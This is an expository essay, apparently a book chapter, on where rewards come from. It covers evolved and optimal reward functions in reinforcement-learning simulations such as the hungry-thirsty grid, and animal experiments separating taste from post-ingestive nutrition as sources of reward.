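The new boundary also affects psychology's old distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic motivation. Motivation is extrinsic when an animal acts to get a particular outcome, such as food, and intrinsic when the activity is enjoyable in itself, as play is. If every reward signal comes from inside the body, an internal source cannot distinguish intrinsic motivation from extrinsic. Another proposal, from the psychologist Clark Hull's drive theory, was that animals are curious only because they have learned that exploring leads to food, water or some other basic need. Singh, Lewis and colleagues review the evidence against this in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*.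 Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach a new place. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn that exploring meets other needs. The opportunity to explore also continues to reinforce behaviour, whereas a conditioned reinforcer loses its effect when it is no longer paired with a primary reward. Singh and colleagues therefore treat exploration as an innate primary reward, like food.

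### What makes a reward function optimal

Their definition of an optimal reward function has four ingredients: a learner *A*, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments and a fitness function *F*. To test a candidate *r*, we give it to the learner, place the learner in a randomly chosen environment *E* and let it learn for a lifetime. This produces a history *h*, which *F* scores. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average fitness:

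$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\,[F(h)]$$

The agent never receives its fitness score. It learns only from reward, and fitness determines which reward function wins.

An obvious candidate for the reward function is fitness itself. If fitness is the number of children, for example, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each birth and 0 otherwise. If the candidates include this reward function, the optimal one cannot do worse, by definition, so the experiments can only show how much better another reward function does, and why. Another reward function would give no lasting advantage to an agent with unlimited time, an unchanging environment and a learning method that always finds the best policy eventually. But fitness depends on the agent's whole lifetime, including the time it spends learning.

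### Hunger and thirst

The first experiment used a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps to walk through. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, with the corners chosen at random for each agent and fixed for its lifetime. Eating relieved the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Corners are at least five moves apart, so on at least four out of ten trips from water to food, the agent would be thirsty again before it arrived.

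The agents used Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that estimates the value of each action in each state. They usually took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes acted at random. Their state included their position, but their reward depended only on whether they were hungry and whether they were thirsty. That gives four combinations, each with a reward between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 such reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. This was the best one:

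| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

While the agent is hungry, its reward is 0.04 lower on each step when it is also thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that outperformed the best fitness-based one included a penalty of this kind, and fitness peaked sharply when the penalty was about 0.04. The odd-looking difference between the rewards of 1.0 and 0.5 for not being hungry probably means little, because the agents were almost always hungry.

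The penalty probably helps because it gives the agent quick feedback. The reward rises from −0.05 to −0.01 as soon as the agent drinks, whereas with a fitness-based reward, drinking makes no difference to reward until the agent has crossed the grid and eaten.

A larger penalty can lead the agent to treat a means as an end, as in the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst far more of the time than the best one did, but those agents did not eat often enough. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, reused the grid but excluded reward functions that made being free of thirst at least as rewarding as eating, for which the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking.

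Rewarding fitness alone worked badly. The worst version gave a positive reward for not being hungry and 0 for everything else. A fitness-based reward that could also penalise hunger did better, probably because it encouraged agents to explore. The agents' initial value estimates were all close to 0, so a small negative reward for each hungry step lowers the estimate for an action when an agent tries it, making untried actions look better. With a reward of 0 for hungry steps, agents lack this incentive to try something new before their first meal.

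### Opening empty boxes

The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes in random corners of the same grid. A closed box contained prey. When the agent opened a box, the box was half-open for one step, and the prey escaped unless the agent ate it during that step. The box then opened fully, and an open box closed again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Each meal added 1 to fitness. The reward could depend on hunger and the state of the boxes, and Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions.

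In one condition, the boxes contained food throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the other, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so nothing an agent did in that time could directly raise its fitness. Singh and colleagues list the best reward function for each condition:

| State | Food throughout | Food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
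| Fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In both conditions, a hungry agent gets more reward when a box is half-open than at other times. Agents with the reward function in the right-hand column learned to find and open boxes while they were still empty. When food appeared at step 10,000, they immediately began eating at a nearly constant rate. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food. They also tended to wait beside one box until it closed, whereas agents with the best reward function ran back and forth between the two boxes, which usually produced more meals.

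Singh and colleagues compare the opening of empty boxes to play, but the agents had no foresight. The search counted the meals eaten in the second half of each life, so it favoured a reward for half-open boxes. A general curiosity did not emerge because the candidate reward functions could refer only to boxes and hunger.

### Rewards that make up for a weak learner

Another experiment in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* tested a form of curiosity. A simulated bird looked for worms in three dead-end corridors and could see a worm only from the same square. After the bird ate one, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird built a model of its world and planned its actions, but the model rested on the assumption that the bird's current observation contained everything relevant, so it kept no record of which corridors the bird had just checked.

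| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| For eating and for actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

Birds rewarded only for eating did far worse than birds that moved at random. Once a bird had found a worm somewhere, its model kept predicting food there, and the bird got stuck. The best reward function gave much more weight to actions the bird had not taken recently than to eating. This made the bird search the corridors systematically, which compensated for the fault in its model. A shaping bonus that left the optimal policy unchanged could not have had this lasting effect. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis develop the general point that a well-chosen reward can help an agent with limited abilities achieve its designer's goals.

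The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels had made a similar argument about people. A person who fully understood the causal structure of the world would leave more descendants by pursuing only that goal than by also wanting food and sex for their own sake. Since nobody has such an understanding, wanting these intermediate things is an advantage.

The best reward function therefore depends on the learner as well as the environment. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions in a version of the hungry-thirsty grid with 200-step episodes. They varied the discount factor, learning rate and learning algorithm, and ranked the reward functions by how long agents avoided hunger. The rankings from different settings were largely uncorrelated. If the same is true of animals, biologists need to know how an animal learns, as well as what it needs, to work out its reward function.

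Booth and colleagues also asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function for the grid, and 53% of them wrote a reward function whose optimal policy was not the intended behaviour. They tended to choose each reward by asking how good an action was in a given state, which is closer to judging value, and did not consider how the rewards would add up. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, gave 11 practitioners a measure of how well a reward function's ranking of whole courses of behaviour agreed with a person's. The practitioners were 41% more successful at picking reward functions that worked in the grid when they used the measure.

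### Fitness, reward and value

The framework adds a third level above reward and value.

| | What it scores | What changes it | In the hungry-thirsty grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | A whole lifetime | Nothing; the experimenter sets it | Number of steps without hunger |
| Reward | One step | Selection between lifetimes | High for being fed, slightly lower for thirst when hungry |
| Value | The future from one state or action | Learning within a lifetime | High for walking towards water when thirsty |

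Singh and colleagues propose that reward captures what all the environments have in common, while value captures what is particular to one. For example, drinking helps in every version of the grid, so a penalty for thirst is useful wherever the water is. But the water's location differs between lifetimes, so each agent has to learn it. One agent learned a policy of moving back and forth between its food and water. Elsewhere in the grid, where it had little experience, its policy was mostly random.

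The experiments illustrate this division of labour but hardly test it. None of the candidate reward functions in the grid could depend on location, so location could only affect value. A stronger test would allow rewards that depend on location and check whether the selected reward did so only when the corners stayed the same. The candidates could differ in how they treated thirst, so the penalty is more informative.

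Only selection between lifetimes can correct a reward function, so an agent whose environment has changed may become very good at getting rewards that no longer increase its fitness. Every primary reward carries this risk to some degree. Singh and colleagues note that sex is more closely connected with reproductive success than childhood play is, but that both only predict it. They see the difference between extrinsic and intrinsic reward as a matter of how direct this connection is.

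### Rewards that evolve through birth and death

In these experiments, the experimenter calculated each agent's fitness and selected the fittest. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, used no fitness score. Their agents moved around a two-dimensional world, gained energy from food and lost it by moving and by staying alive. Agents with more energy were more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. A child inherited its parent's reward function with random changes but had to learn its behaviour from scratch.

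The reward function had two weights, one for eating and one for the force of the agent's movements, and both started close to 0. After 300 to 400 generations, nearly all agents in all five runs had a positive reward for food. The reward for movement was strongly positive in two runs but slightly negative in the other three, which saves energy. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a positive reward for movement helps newborn agents explore, although it may make experienced ones waste energy. In a smaller world with plentiful food, the weights hardly evolved, probably because agents could survive without good rewards.

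When Kanagawa and Doya gave agents a poisonous food that reduced their energy, the agents in most runs evolved a positive reward for eating it. The reward for normal food was larger, and the populations survived. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that selection keeps the most important reward stable but lets less important ones vary. A reward can therefore persist in a population without benefiting the agents that have it.

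Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators. They reason that prey need an inborn fear of predators because no animal can learn from its own death, and they model this fear as a negative reward for seeing a predator. In three of five runs, most prey evolved this fear. In the other two, most evolved a positive reward for seeing predators, along with a strong positive reward for seeing other prey. Grouping may have protected these prey instead. In a run where both strategies coexisted, one lineage formed larger groups and the other turned away from predators more sharply.

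Other agents lived in a world without predators but with fixed pits. They lost 10 units of energy each time they hit a pit and gained only 1 from each piece of food. Even so, agents evolved a positive reward for seeing pits in all five runs that Kanagawa and Doya report. Food tended to accumulate around the pits, so a pit was a sign of food as well as a danger. Kanagawa and Doya excluded two runs in which the population died out, so the results describe only the reward functions of populations that survived.

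*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes the opposite approach, rewarding agents directly for the survival of their genes. An agent would get a reward for each related genotype still alive, in proportion to the genes that genotype shares with the agent's own. The agent would have to learn how to keep its genes alive. The earlier experiments suggest that this could be difficult, because a single meal or escape may have little immediate effect on the reward.

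Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, evolve a variety of reward functions for artificial agents. Language models write each reward function as a short program, and a new agent trains on it. The reward function survives if this agent scores higher on it than a random policy and every other agent in the population. This selects for rewards that an agent can learn to obtain, whether or not they are useful for anything else. To test their usefulness, Bolouri and colleagues combined the trained agents' policies to perform ten new tasks in a card game. After 10,000 episodes of practice, the combinations outperformed agents trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 episodes.

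### Survival without an optimum

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) agree that standard theory fails to explain where rewards come from, but they object to treating evolution as a search for the best solution to a fixed problem. In their view, evolution has no objective, only the minimal criterion that an organism survive long enough to reproduce. Many kinds of organism can meet this criterion, and none has to be the best possible.

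This problem affects the word "optimal" more than the experiments. Singh and colleagues state that their arguments require only that some reward functions have an advantage over others. Still, some of the later results fit better with a minimal criterion, under which a reward function only has to be good enough. If selection always found the single best reward function, it would be hard to explain why so many simulated agents evolved a reward for eating poison. Under a minimal criterion, we should expect reward functions to vary wherever mistakes do little to reduce fitness.

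Hamidi and Deacon also suggest that a kind of natural selection may happen inside the brain, with patterns of neural activity copying themselves, varying and competing. This process could produce new reward functions during an animal's life, which would make the line between what evolution supplies and what the animal learns less clear. They acknowledge that these mechanisms are hypothetical.

Finally, they object that evolution alone cannot explain what an agent is, because natural selection requires organisms that already maintain and reproduce themselves. The agents in the hungry-thirsty grid do neither, and they live for 75,000 steps even if they never eat. Kanagawa and Doya's agents can starve, but only because the programmers wrote rules for energy, birth and death.

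### From the grid to animals

The grid shows that selection for eating alone can favour a reward for drinking, and that the fitness-based reward can work poorly for an agent that has to learn. A toy example is enough to establish that both are possible.

The simulation is much weaker evidence about how animals came to have their rewards. Dehydration kills real animals, so thirst is directly connected to their fitness, and Singh and colleagues deliberately left that connection out. Evolution also does not test every candidate reward on a list, and no experimenter chooses in advance which features of the world a reward can depend on. The penalty of 0.04 is specific to this grid and this learner. Singh and colleagues say that computational reinforcement learning is not a theory of how animals learn.

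Researchers can read a simulated agent's reward function in its code, but they have to infer an animal's from its behaviour or brain. A food pellet has many properties that could trigger the animal's reward signal. To find out which ones do, experimenters have to separate properties that normally occur together, such as sweetness and calories.

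## Food experiments on what the animal finds rewarding

In a typical learning experiment, a machine gives a hungry animal a food pellet or a little juice, and the experimenter records this as the reward. The corridor example did the same by letting each pellet trigger a reward of 1. This working definition is convenient because pellets are easy to count, but the reward itself is internal, so the experimenter can't observe it by looking at the food.

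The pellet's taste and its effects after the animal swallows it also come between the pellet and the internal signal. The animal senses the taste at once. The later effects, which researchers call post-ingestive, occur as the stomach fills and sugar passes from the gut into the blood. Setting "food = 1" assumes that the object, its taste, its post-ingestive effects and the internal signal all occur together. With ordinary food they usually do, so experimenters have had to use artificial sweeteners, stomach tubes, genetically altered mice and lasers to separate them.

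If taste and nutrition are each rewarding, a pellet gives the animal one reward from taste within a second and another from nutrition some minutes later. An experimenter who records a single reward of 1 at the moment of delivery then gets both the amount and the timing wrong.

### The charge of circularity

Thorndike's law of effect explains learning by the satisfaction that follows a response. In a 1947 review of the law, the psychologist Leo Postman objected that researchers can usually find out whether an event is satisfying only by running a learning experiment, so they cannot then cite the satisfaction as the cause of the learning. He wrote that a critic might reword Thorndike's definition as "The animal does what it does because it does it". Postman thought this parody a little unfair, but the same circular reasoning can undermine any claim about what an animal finds rewarding. If "sweetness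 is rewarding" means only that rats learned when they got something sweet, it doesn't explain why they learned.

Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, replied with a story about a Martian scientist who has never felt a need or a satisfaction. The Martian watches a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after some trials it nearly always turns right. A right turn brings the rat closer to a green wall, twists its body to the right, puts it in a box made of knotty wood, moves it nearer to the North Pole and to a dynamo across the campus, and leads it to a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian changes these consequences one at a time with fresh rats. Only the seeds affect whether the rats come to favor the right turn, and their effect is much stronger when a rat has not eaten for 23 hours.

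The reply to Postman depends on the Martian's next finding, that the seeds also strengthen lever pressing, chain pulling and marble rolling. Meehl uses the term "trans-situational reinforcer" for a stimulus that strengthens every response an animal can learn. His Weak Law of Effect is the claim that all reinforcers are trans-situational. A researcher could refute it by finding an event that strengthens one response but not another that the animal is known to be able to learn. Once the Martian has tested the seeds in the maze, "the rat learned to press the lever because it got seeds" is an ordinary causal explanation, which Meehl compares to saying that a door keeps closing because it has a spring on the other side.

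He allowed for exceptions. He thought it would be nearly impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room and put it in a box, even with food as the reinforcer, because the cat would eat the liver. He also expected researchers to find reinforcers nobody had thought of. His colleague Wilse Webb had preliminary evidence that the click of an empty food dispenser could reinforce a rat's behaviour even if the rat had never heard the click together with food. Food dispensers usually click when they deliver a pellet, so this is another reason to doubt that the pellet accounts for all the learning.

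Meehl's method deals with the circularity, but it identifies which objects are reinforcing, not why they are. The Martian varied the wall and the direction of the turn but always delivered whole seeds. Seeds that reinforce behavior in the maze and at the lever might do so because of their taste, their calories or both.

### Sweetness without calories

Saccharin tastes sweet but passes through the body chemically unchanged, so experimenters can use it to provide a sweet taste without nutrition. Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby used it in *Reward Value of a Non-Nutritive Sweet Taste* (1950) to test Clark Hull's theory that events reinforce behaviour by reducing a drive such as hunger. Hungry rats preferred a saccharin solution to water and learned when saccharin was the only reward, although it did not reduce their hunger. Saccharin should have had no value to them if their internal reward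 signal reflected only the relief of a need. Sheffield and Roby compared this to sham feeding, in which an animal eats but gets no nourishment from the food.

The saccharin in such experiments was dissolved in water, which is itself a reinforcer for a thirsty rat. Other researchers removed this complication by mixing saccharin with kaolin, an inert clay, and pressing the mixture into dry pellets. Rats ran down a runway for these pellets for 250 trials with no sign of losing interest.

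A preference for sweetness can harm an animal. In 1967 Elliot Valenstein let rats choose between 3% glucose and a 0.25% saccharin solution. Well-fed rats preferred the glucose, but during 30 days of food restriction, when they needed the calories most, rats preferred the saccharin. This result does not always recur, but Valenstein noted that when it does, the preference may cause avoidable starvation.

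Saccharin is a weaker reinforcer than sugar in some respects. *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food* (Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues, 2012) compared taste and nutrition in several tasks. Taste alone produced a preference and raised consumption, but animals responded more and more over time only with sucrose (table sugar). An experimenter who measured only preference would have missed this difference.

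The argument from saccharin also assumes that saccharin affects only the tongue. Valenstein and Weber, in *Potentiation of Insulin Coma by Saccharin*, tested this by giving rats a dose of insulin that would kill about half of them, along with saccharin, water or glucose to drink. Glucose protected the rats. Over nine tests with 154 rats in the saccharin and water groups, significantly more of the saccharin drinkers died than of the water drinkers, so saccharin affects the body even though it has no calories. One possible reason is that it causes the pancreas to release insulin.

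### Food that bypasses the tongue

In 1952 Neal Miller and Marion Kessen ran the opposite experiment, giving rats nutrition without taste by injecting milk through a tube directly into the stomach. The rats learned when this was the reward, but they learned faster when they drank the milk. So taste and nutrition could each reinforce behaviour when tested separately.

Miller and Kessen took their result, including the advantage of drinking, as support for drive reduction. Kohn had earlier compared 14 cubic centimetres of milk taken by mouth with the same amount injected into the stomach and with an injection of salt water. Injected milk reduced hunger, and milk by mouth reduced it more, so on Hull's theory drinking should be the stronger reward. But Miller and Kessen's result fits equally well with the idea that taste is rewarding in itself.

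Nutrients in the stomach can also change how an animal responds to a taste. In 1968, Garvin Holman let hungry rats drink a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes and then infused a nutritious liquid diet into their stomachs. The rats came to prefer that flavour. The solution had no calories, so the preference must have come from what happened in the gut afterwards. Sclafani (2016), in *Ingestive Classics*, calls the experiment a neglected minor classic.

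Instead of bypassing taste with a stomach tube, which is an unnatural way to eat, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008), in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, used "sweet-blind" mice. These mice lacked the gene *Trpm5*, without which taste cells cannot pass on a sweet signal. The mice drank normally and had repeated experience with water and with sucrose solution. Both normal and sweet-blind mice came to drink more sucrose than water. When the researchers repeated the experiment with sucralose, an artificial sweetener, normal mice drank more sucralose than water, but sweet-blind mice did not. This rules out the possibility that the sweet-blind mice could still taste sweetness a little.

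The second source of reward seems to be glucose, or something that glucose does, rather than calories in general. "Nutrition", like "food", is therefore a loose label for what sets off the signal. The review *Dietary sugars* describes a later experiment in which sweet-blind mice had access to two bottles for 24 hours at a time. They learned to prefer glucose to water but did not learn to prefer fructose, another sugar with about as many calories per gram.

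Oliveira-Maia, Roberts and colleagues put glucose directly into rats' blood to find out where the detection happens (*Intravascular Food Reward*, 2011). They first recorded which of two water bottles each rat preferred. Then, for two days, the rats drank plain water from the less preferred side, and each lick triggered a small infusion of glucose into a vein, up to 3 millilitres in all. On two other days they drank plain water from the preferred side, and the infusion contained no glucose. In the final test, both bottles held water and there were no infusions, so any change in preference had to come from what the rats had learned.

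| Infusion | Rats | Preference for that side before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% glucose, jugular vein | 10 | 14% | 12% |
| 22.5% glucose, jugular vein | 7 | 18% | 63% |
| 50% glucose, jugular vein | 11 | 13% | 82% |
| Saccharin, jugular vein | 5 | 19% | 30% |
| 5% glucose, hepatic portal vein | 10 | 17% | 69% |
| 5% mannitol, hepatic portal vein | 5 | 14% | 6% |

The jugular vein carries blood from the head to the heart. The hepatic portal vein carries blood from the gut to the liver, including the sugar absorbed after a meal. The changes for saccharin and for mannitol, a sweet-tasting control for the effects of concentrated fluid, were not statistically significant.

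We could learn little about eating from the jugular vein results alone, because the two effective doses raised peak blood sugar to more than four times its starting level, whereas an effective dose of glucose by mouth raised it by only about a third. The weaker solution infused into the portal vein was much closer to a meal. It raised sugar in blood from the tail to the same peak as the ineffective jugular dose, about 170% of the starting level, but only the portal infusion changed what the rats preferred. The rats tasted only water throughout. Oliveira-Maia and colleagues infer that there is a glucose sensor somewhere in the abdomen.

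### A sweetener that beats sugar

Mice prefer sucrose to sucralose, a sugar-free sweetener. If they do so because sucrose triggers an additional signal after they swallow it, an experimenter should be able to reverse the preference by supplying that signal artificially. Ana Domingos and colleagues activated dopamine neurons while mice drank sucralose, and the mice then chose sucralose over sucrose.

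Domingos, Sordillo and colleagues (2013), in *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar*, looked for a step between glucose and dopamine. Melanin concentrating hormone (MCH) neurons fire more when glucose levels rise. The researchers bred mice whose MCH neurons responded to light and implanted optical fibres in their brains. Every five licks at the sucralose bottle turned on a laser for a second. Control mice, whose neurons did not respond to light, took 82% of their licks from the sucrose bottle, while mice with light-sensitive neurons took 20%. Each group had only four mice, but the difference was very large. Conversely, when the researchers destroyed the MCH neurons, the mice lost their preference for sucrose over sucralose.

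But the mice showed no preference for plain water when it was paired with the laser. If reward were simply the sum of a value for taste and a value for nutrition, we would expect the laser to make water more attractive too. Activating these neurons seems to increase the effect of a sweet taste but do little on its own. The neurons cannot carry the entire nutrient signal, since sweet-blind mice, which cannot taste sucrose, still learn to prefer it.

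Activating dopamine neurons directly reinforces behaviour even without a sweet taste. Dore, Krotenko and colleagues (2020), in *Nesfatin-1 decreases the motivational and rewarding value of food*, used this effect to measure how much mice valued sucrose, offering it in one bottle and sucralose with laser stimulation of dopamine neurons in the other. Mice that had fasted for six to eight hours chose sucrose more often than mice with free access to food, and an injection of nesfatin-1, a peptide that reduces appetite, removed the increase. The sucrose solution was the same every time, so a fixed reward of 1 per sip would not have captured this change in preference.

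Dore and colleagues use "reward value" to mean how strongly a mouse prefers one bottle to another. This preference presumably depends on both the reward at a single step and the expected return, but it is not the same as either. Dopamine neurons appear to signal prediction errors, so the laser may mimic the effect of a drink that is always better than expected, which no real drink could be for long.

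### Eating more without liking it more

People can say how much they like a food, so an experimenter can compare their ratings with what they eat. Ribeiro, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Postingestive reward acts through behavioral reinforcement and is conserved in obesity*, hid calories in yogurt by adding maltodextrin, a starchy carbohydrate with little taste. The maltodextrin was easier to detect than earlier researchers had assumed. When 18 volunteers tried to pick out the yogurt with maltodextrin from sets of three, 94% succeeded, against 33% expected by chance. They seemed to recognize it by its texture. After Ribeiro and colleagues added a flavourless thickener to the plain yogurt, another group's success rate fell to 36%.

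In the main experiment, 52 healthy volunteers ate two flavours of yogurt at home on alternate days, two days for each flavour. One flavour had about 100 hidden kilocalories and the other about 2. Afterwards they ate more of both flavours, but their intake of the higher-calorie flavour increased more. Their pleasantness ratings did not change. The shift in intake appeared only among the 28 people who had not favoured the higher-calorie flavour before the training.

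Ribeiro and colleagues had expected obesity to weaken this kind of learning. In a second experiment with 61 people, they found no significant difference between patients with obesity, patients who had had weight-loss surgery and healthy controls. The obesity group had only 11 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

These results make it risky to use pleasure as a measure of reward, because a questionnaire about pleasure would have found no effect of the hidden calories. Some earlier experiments with flavoured drinks found modest increases in liking, but the participants may have been able to detect the maltodextrin.

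### Hungry animals that do not look for food

Food for a hungry animal is the standard example of a primary reinforcer. In *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, Burton and Balleine (2022) argue that even food's reinforcing effect involves learning. An animal has to connect the taste, smell and look of a particular food with an internal state that responds to nutrients, a process they call evaluative conditioning. After this, the sight of meat can make the animal salivate, and meat can serve as the reinforcer in further learning, as when a dog learns that a bell predicts meat.

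Some of their evidence comes from young rats. In experiments by Moll, rats that went without food for the first time ate much less than they needed when food became available, but ate more with experience. Changizi and colleagues found that hungry rat pups did not look for food unless they had previously eaten while hungry. Thirsty pups behaved similarly towards water.

Milk in the mouth can still be rewarding to rats on the first day of life. *Appetitive learning in 1-day-old rat pups* (Johanson, 1979) reports that pups learned to push upward into a cloth-covered paddle when this brought a small infusion of milk into the mouth. When there were two paddles with different smells and positions, the pups learned to probe the one that produced milk. Changizi's pups may not yet have learned that food is worth looking for when they are hungry, which is an early form of incentive learning. A reward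 signal that responds to milk on the tongue does not make a hungry animal search for something it has never eaten while hungry.

Animals seem to need no such learning for salt. *Parallels and Overlap* (Hsu, McCutcheon and Roitman, 2018) describes how animals that have lost too much sodium eagerly drink strong salt solutions the first time they encounter one. Rats with enough sodium react to the same solution with a mixture of acceptance and disgust. The response to the taste of salt, and its dependence on need, must therefore be largely inherited. Salt may differ from nutritious foods in this way because it has one characteristic taste, whereas they have thousands, too many for an inherited list to cover.

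Experimenters can also produce evaluative conditioning in adult rats by pairing a new taste with nutrients delivered directly into the gut or blood. The rats then drink more of the taste and make more of the mouth and tongue movements they make when accepting food. Burton and Balleine note that these reactions depend on how deprived the animal is. Pairing a taste with nutrients seems to change rats' immediate response to the taste, while the people who ate Ribeiro's yogurt reported no change in pleasantness. The difference might be due to the species or to the measures, since facial movements and ratings are different kinds of evidence.

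### Is sweetness reward or value?

Most of these experiments do not show whether sweetness is a reward in itself or a prediction that nutrition will follow. If it is a prediction, a rat works for saccharin because it, in effect, wrongly expects nutrition. The rat could have learned this prediction from sweet food, or inherited it as an initial value estimate that is already high at birth.

| | Reward in itself | Learned prediction | Inherited prediction that experience can correct |
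|---|---|---|---|
| First sweet taste, before any sweet food | Preferred | Not preferred | Preferred |
| Many sweet tastes without nutrition | Preference lasts | Preference fades | Preference fades |

The second row follows from temporal-difference learning. For a rat that has learned to expect nutrition after a sweet taste, saccharin is like the corridor after the pellets have stopped. At the learning rate used in the corridor example, the value of the taste would fall below a thousandth of its original value after ten tastes. If taste produces reward directly, the rat has no prediction error to correct.

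In *Saccharine preference in rats as a function of age and early experience* (1968), Colavita gave rats saccharin for 165 consecutive days, and their preference for it over water did not decline. A learned prediction should have faded by then. Even if a rat corrected only 1% of the error once a day, the value would have dropped to about a fifth of its original level. The rats' age affected the preference, but earlier experience with saccharin had little or no effect. Colavita concluded that sweetness is a primary reward whose strength depends on maturation. Sheffield and Roby had drawn the same conclusion from shorter experiments.

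One objection is that these rats were also eating ordinary chow. Rats on chow absorb nutrients for much of the day, so nutrition may often follow saccharin by coincidence, and the chow itself may be slightly sweet. Either could maintain a learned association between sweetness and nutrition. But another effect of sweetness fades under similar conditions. Saccharin lowers a rat's blood sugar, and *Conditioned Hypoglycemia* presents evidence that this is a learned preparation for incoming sugar. The drop disappears after long access to saccharin but not after long access to glucose. So rats can learn that saccharin brings no sugar, yet they go on preferring it. The comparison would be stronger if one experiment had tracked both effects in the same rats.

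The other objection is that rats may keep drinking saccharin because of something it does inside the body, since Valenstein and Weber found that it is not inert. The review *Mechanisms and Functions of Sweet Reception in Oral and Extraoral Organs* describes mice that lack one of the two proteins in the sweet receptor. They show no preference for saccharin or sucralose, even in tests lasting a day or two, which is ample time for any bodily effects to influence them. They still prefer sugar at high concentrations, though less strongly than normal mice. The lack of preference for saccharin makes the objection less plausible but does not rule it out, because other organs also have sweet receptors, and these mice lack those too.

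There is less evidence on whether rats learn to like sweetness from their mother's milk. Rat milk contains 2.8% lactose, a mildly sweet sugar, so very few rats enter an experiment without having experienced sweetness and nutrition together. Valenstein and Weber cite one finding that young rats prefer saccharin to a lactose solution, and another that the preference for saccharin may be heritable. Both count against learning as the main source of the liking, but rats could prefer saccharin to lactose because they generalise from a weak sweet taste to a stronger one.

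Sweetness also works in some respects as a learned predictor of calories. Swithers and Davidson gave some rats food sweetened with glucose, which adds calories, and others food sweetened with saccharin, which does not. They hypothesized that sweetness normally prepares the body for calories and that saccharin weakens this preparation. The rats given saccharin, for which sweetness had become a poor predictor of calories, ate more and gained more weight. A taste can be both a reward and a cue, just as the instrumental goal in the three-state example had both a reward and a value.

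Peter Dayan proposed an intermediate view in a 2022 paper whose title describes "liking" as "an early and editable draft" of long-run value. In terms of the shaping theorem, we can treat taste as a provisional reward. A sweet taste gives the animal 1 immediately. If sugar then reaches the gut, the animal keeps the 1, and if nothing arrives, it loses it. Sugar would be worth 1 and saccharin 0, but the animal would get useful feedback on its behaviour without waiting for digestion. Beeler and colleagues' results fit this view fairly well, because taste without nutrition had a weaker effect on behaviour. Colavita's results fit it badly, unless the animal fails to connect the later loss with the drink that caused it.

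On present evidence, sweetness is most likely a reward in itself for rats, as are the post-ingestive effects of glucose. Sweetness probably became a reward because sweet foods in nature usually contain sugar, much as the simulated agents in the hungry-thirsty grid did best when they were penalised for thirst. Rats would behave the same way if sweetness triggered an inherited prediction that experience could not correct, and that prediction would itself function as a reward, because the rats would take it as given and learn everything else from it.

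A better test would use animals raised on food that isn't sweet and give them saccharin only when their stomachs were empty and no food was due for hours. If they ignored it at first and wanted it only after experiencing sweetness with sugar, that would favour a learned prediction. If they wanted it at first and then lost interest, an inherited prediction that experience can correct would be the better explanation. If they kept working for it and learned new responses to get it months later, that would be strong evidence that the taste itself is rewarding.

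### Before calling a delivery a reward

Intake is the easiest thing to measure, but it can mislead. In most of Oliveira-Maia and colleagues' experiments, rats drank less water in sessions with glucose infusions than in control sessions, perhaps because glucose made them feel full. Afterwards, they preferred the side where they had received the effective doses. Judging the infusions by intake alone would have suggested that glucose was unpleasant. A choice test after training, with the same plain water on both sides, separates what the animal learned from how full it is.

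The result of a preference test also depends on which options are compared. *Deletion of the sodium leak channel NALCN in dopamine neurons* (2026) used sweet drinks to check whether a genetic change had altered how mice respond to reward. The researchers tested sucrose against water, saccharin against water, and then sucrose against saccharin. All the groups clearly preferred sucrose to saccharin, a ranking that comparisons with water alone would not have shown.

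Experimenters can use short tests to separate the effect of taste from the later effects of digestion. When they count licks over a short period, an animal has little time to feel any effects of digestion, so its behaviour mostly reflects taste. Over 24 or 48 hours, the animal can learn which bottle contains energy, so a long test alone cannot show whether a preference for sugar began with the taste.

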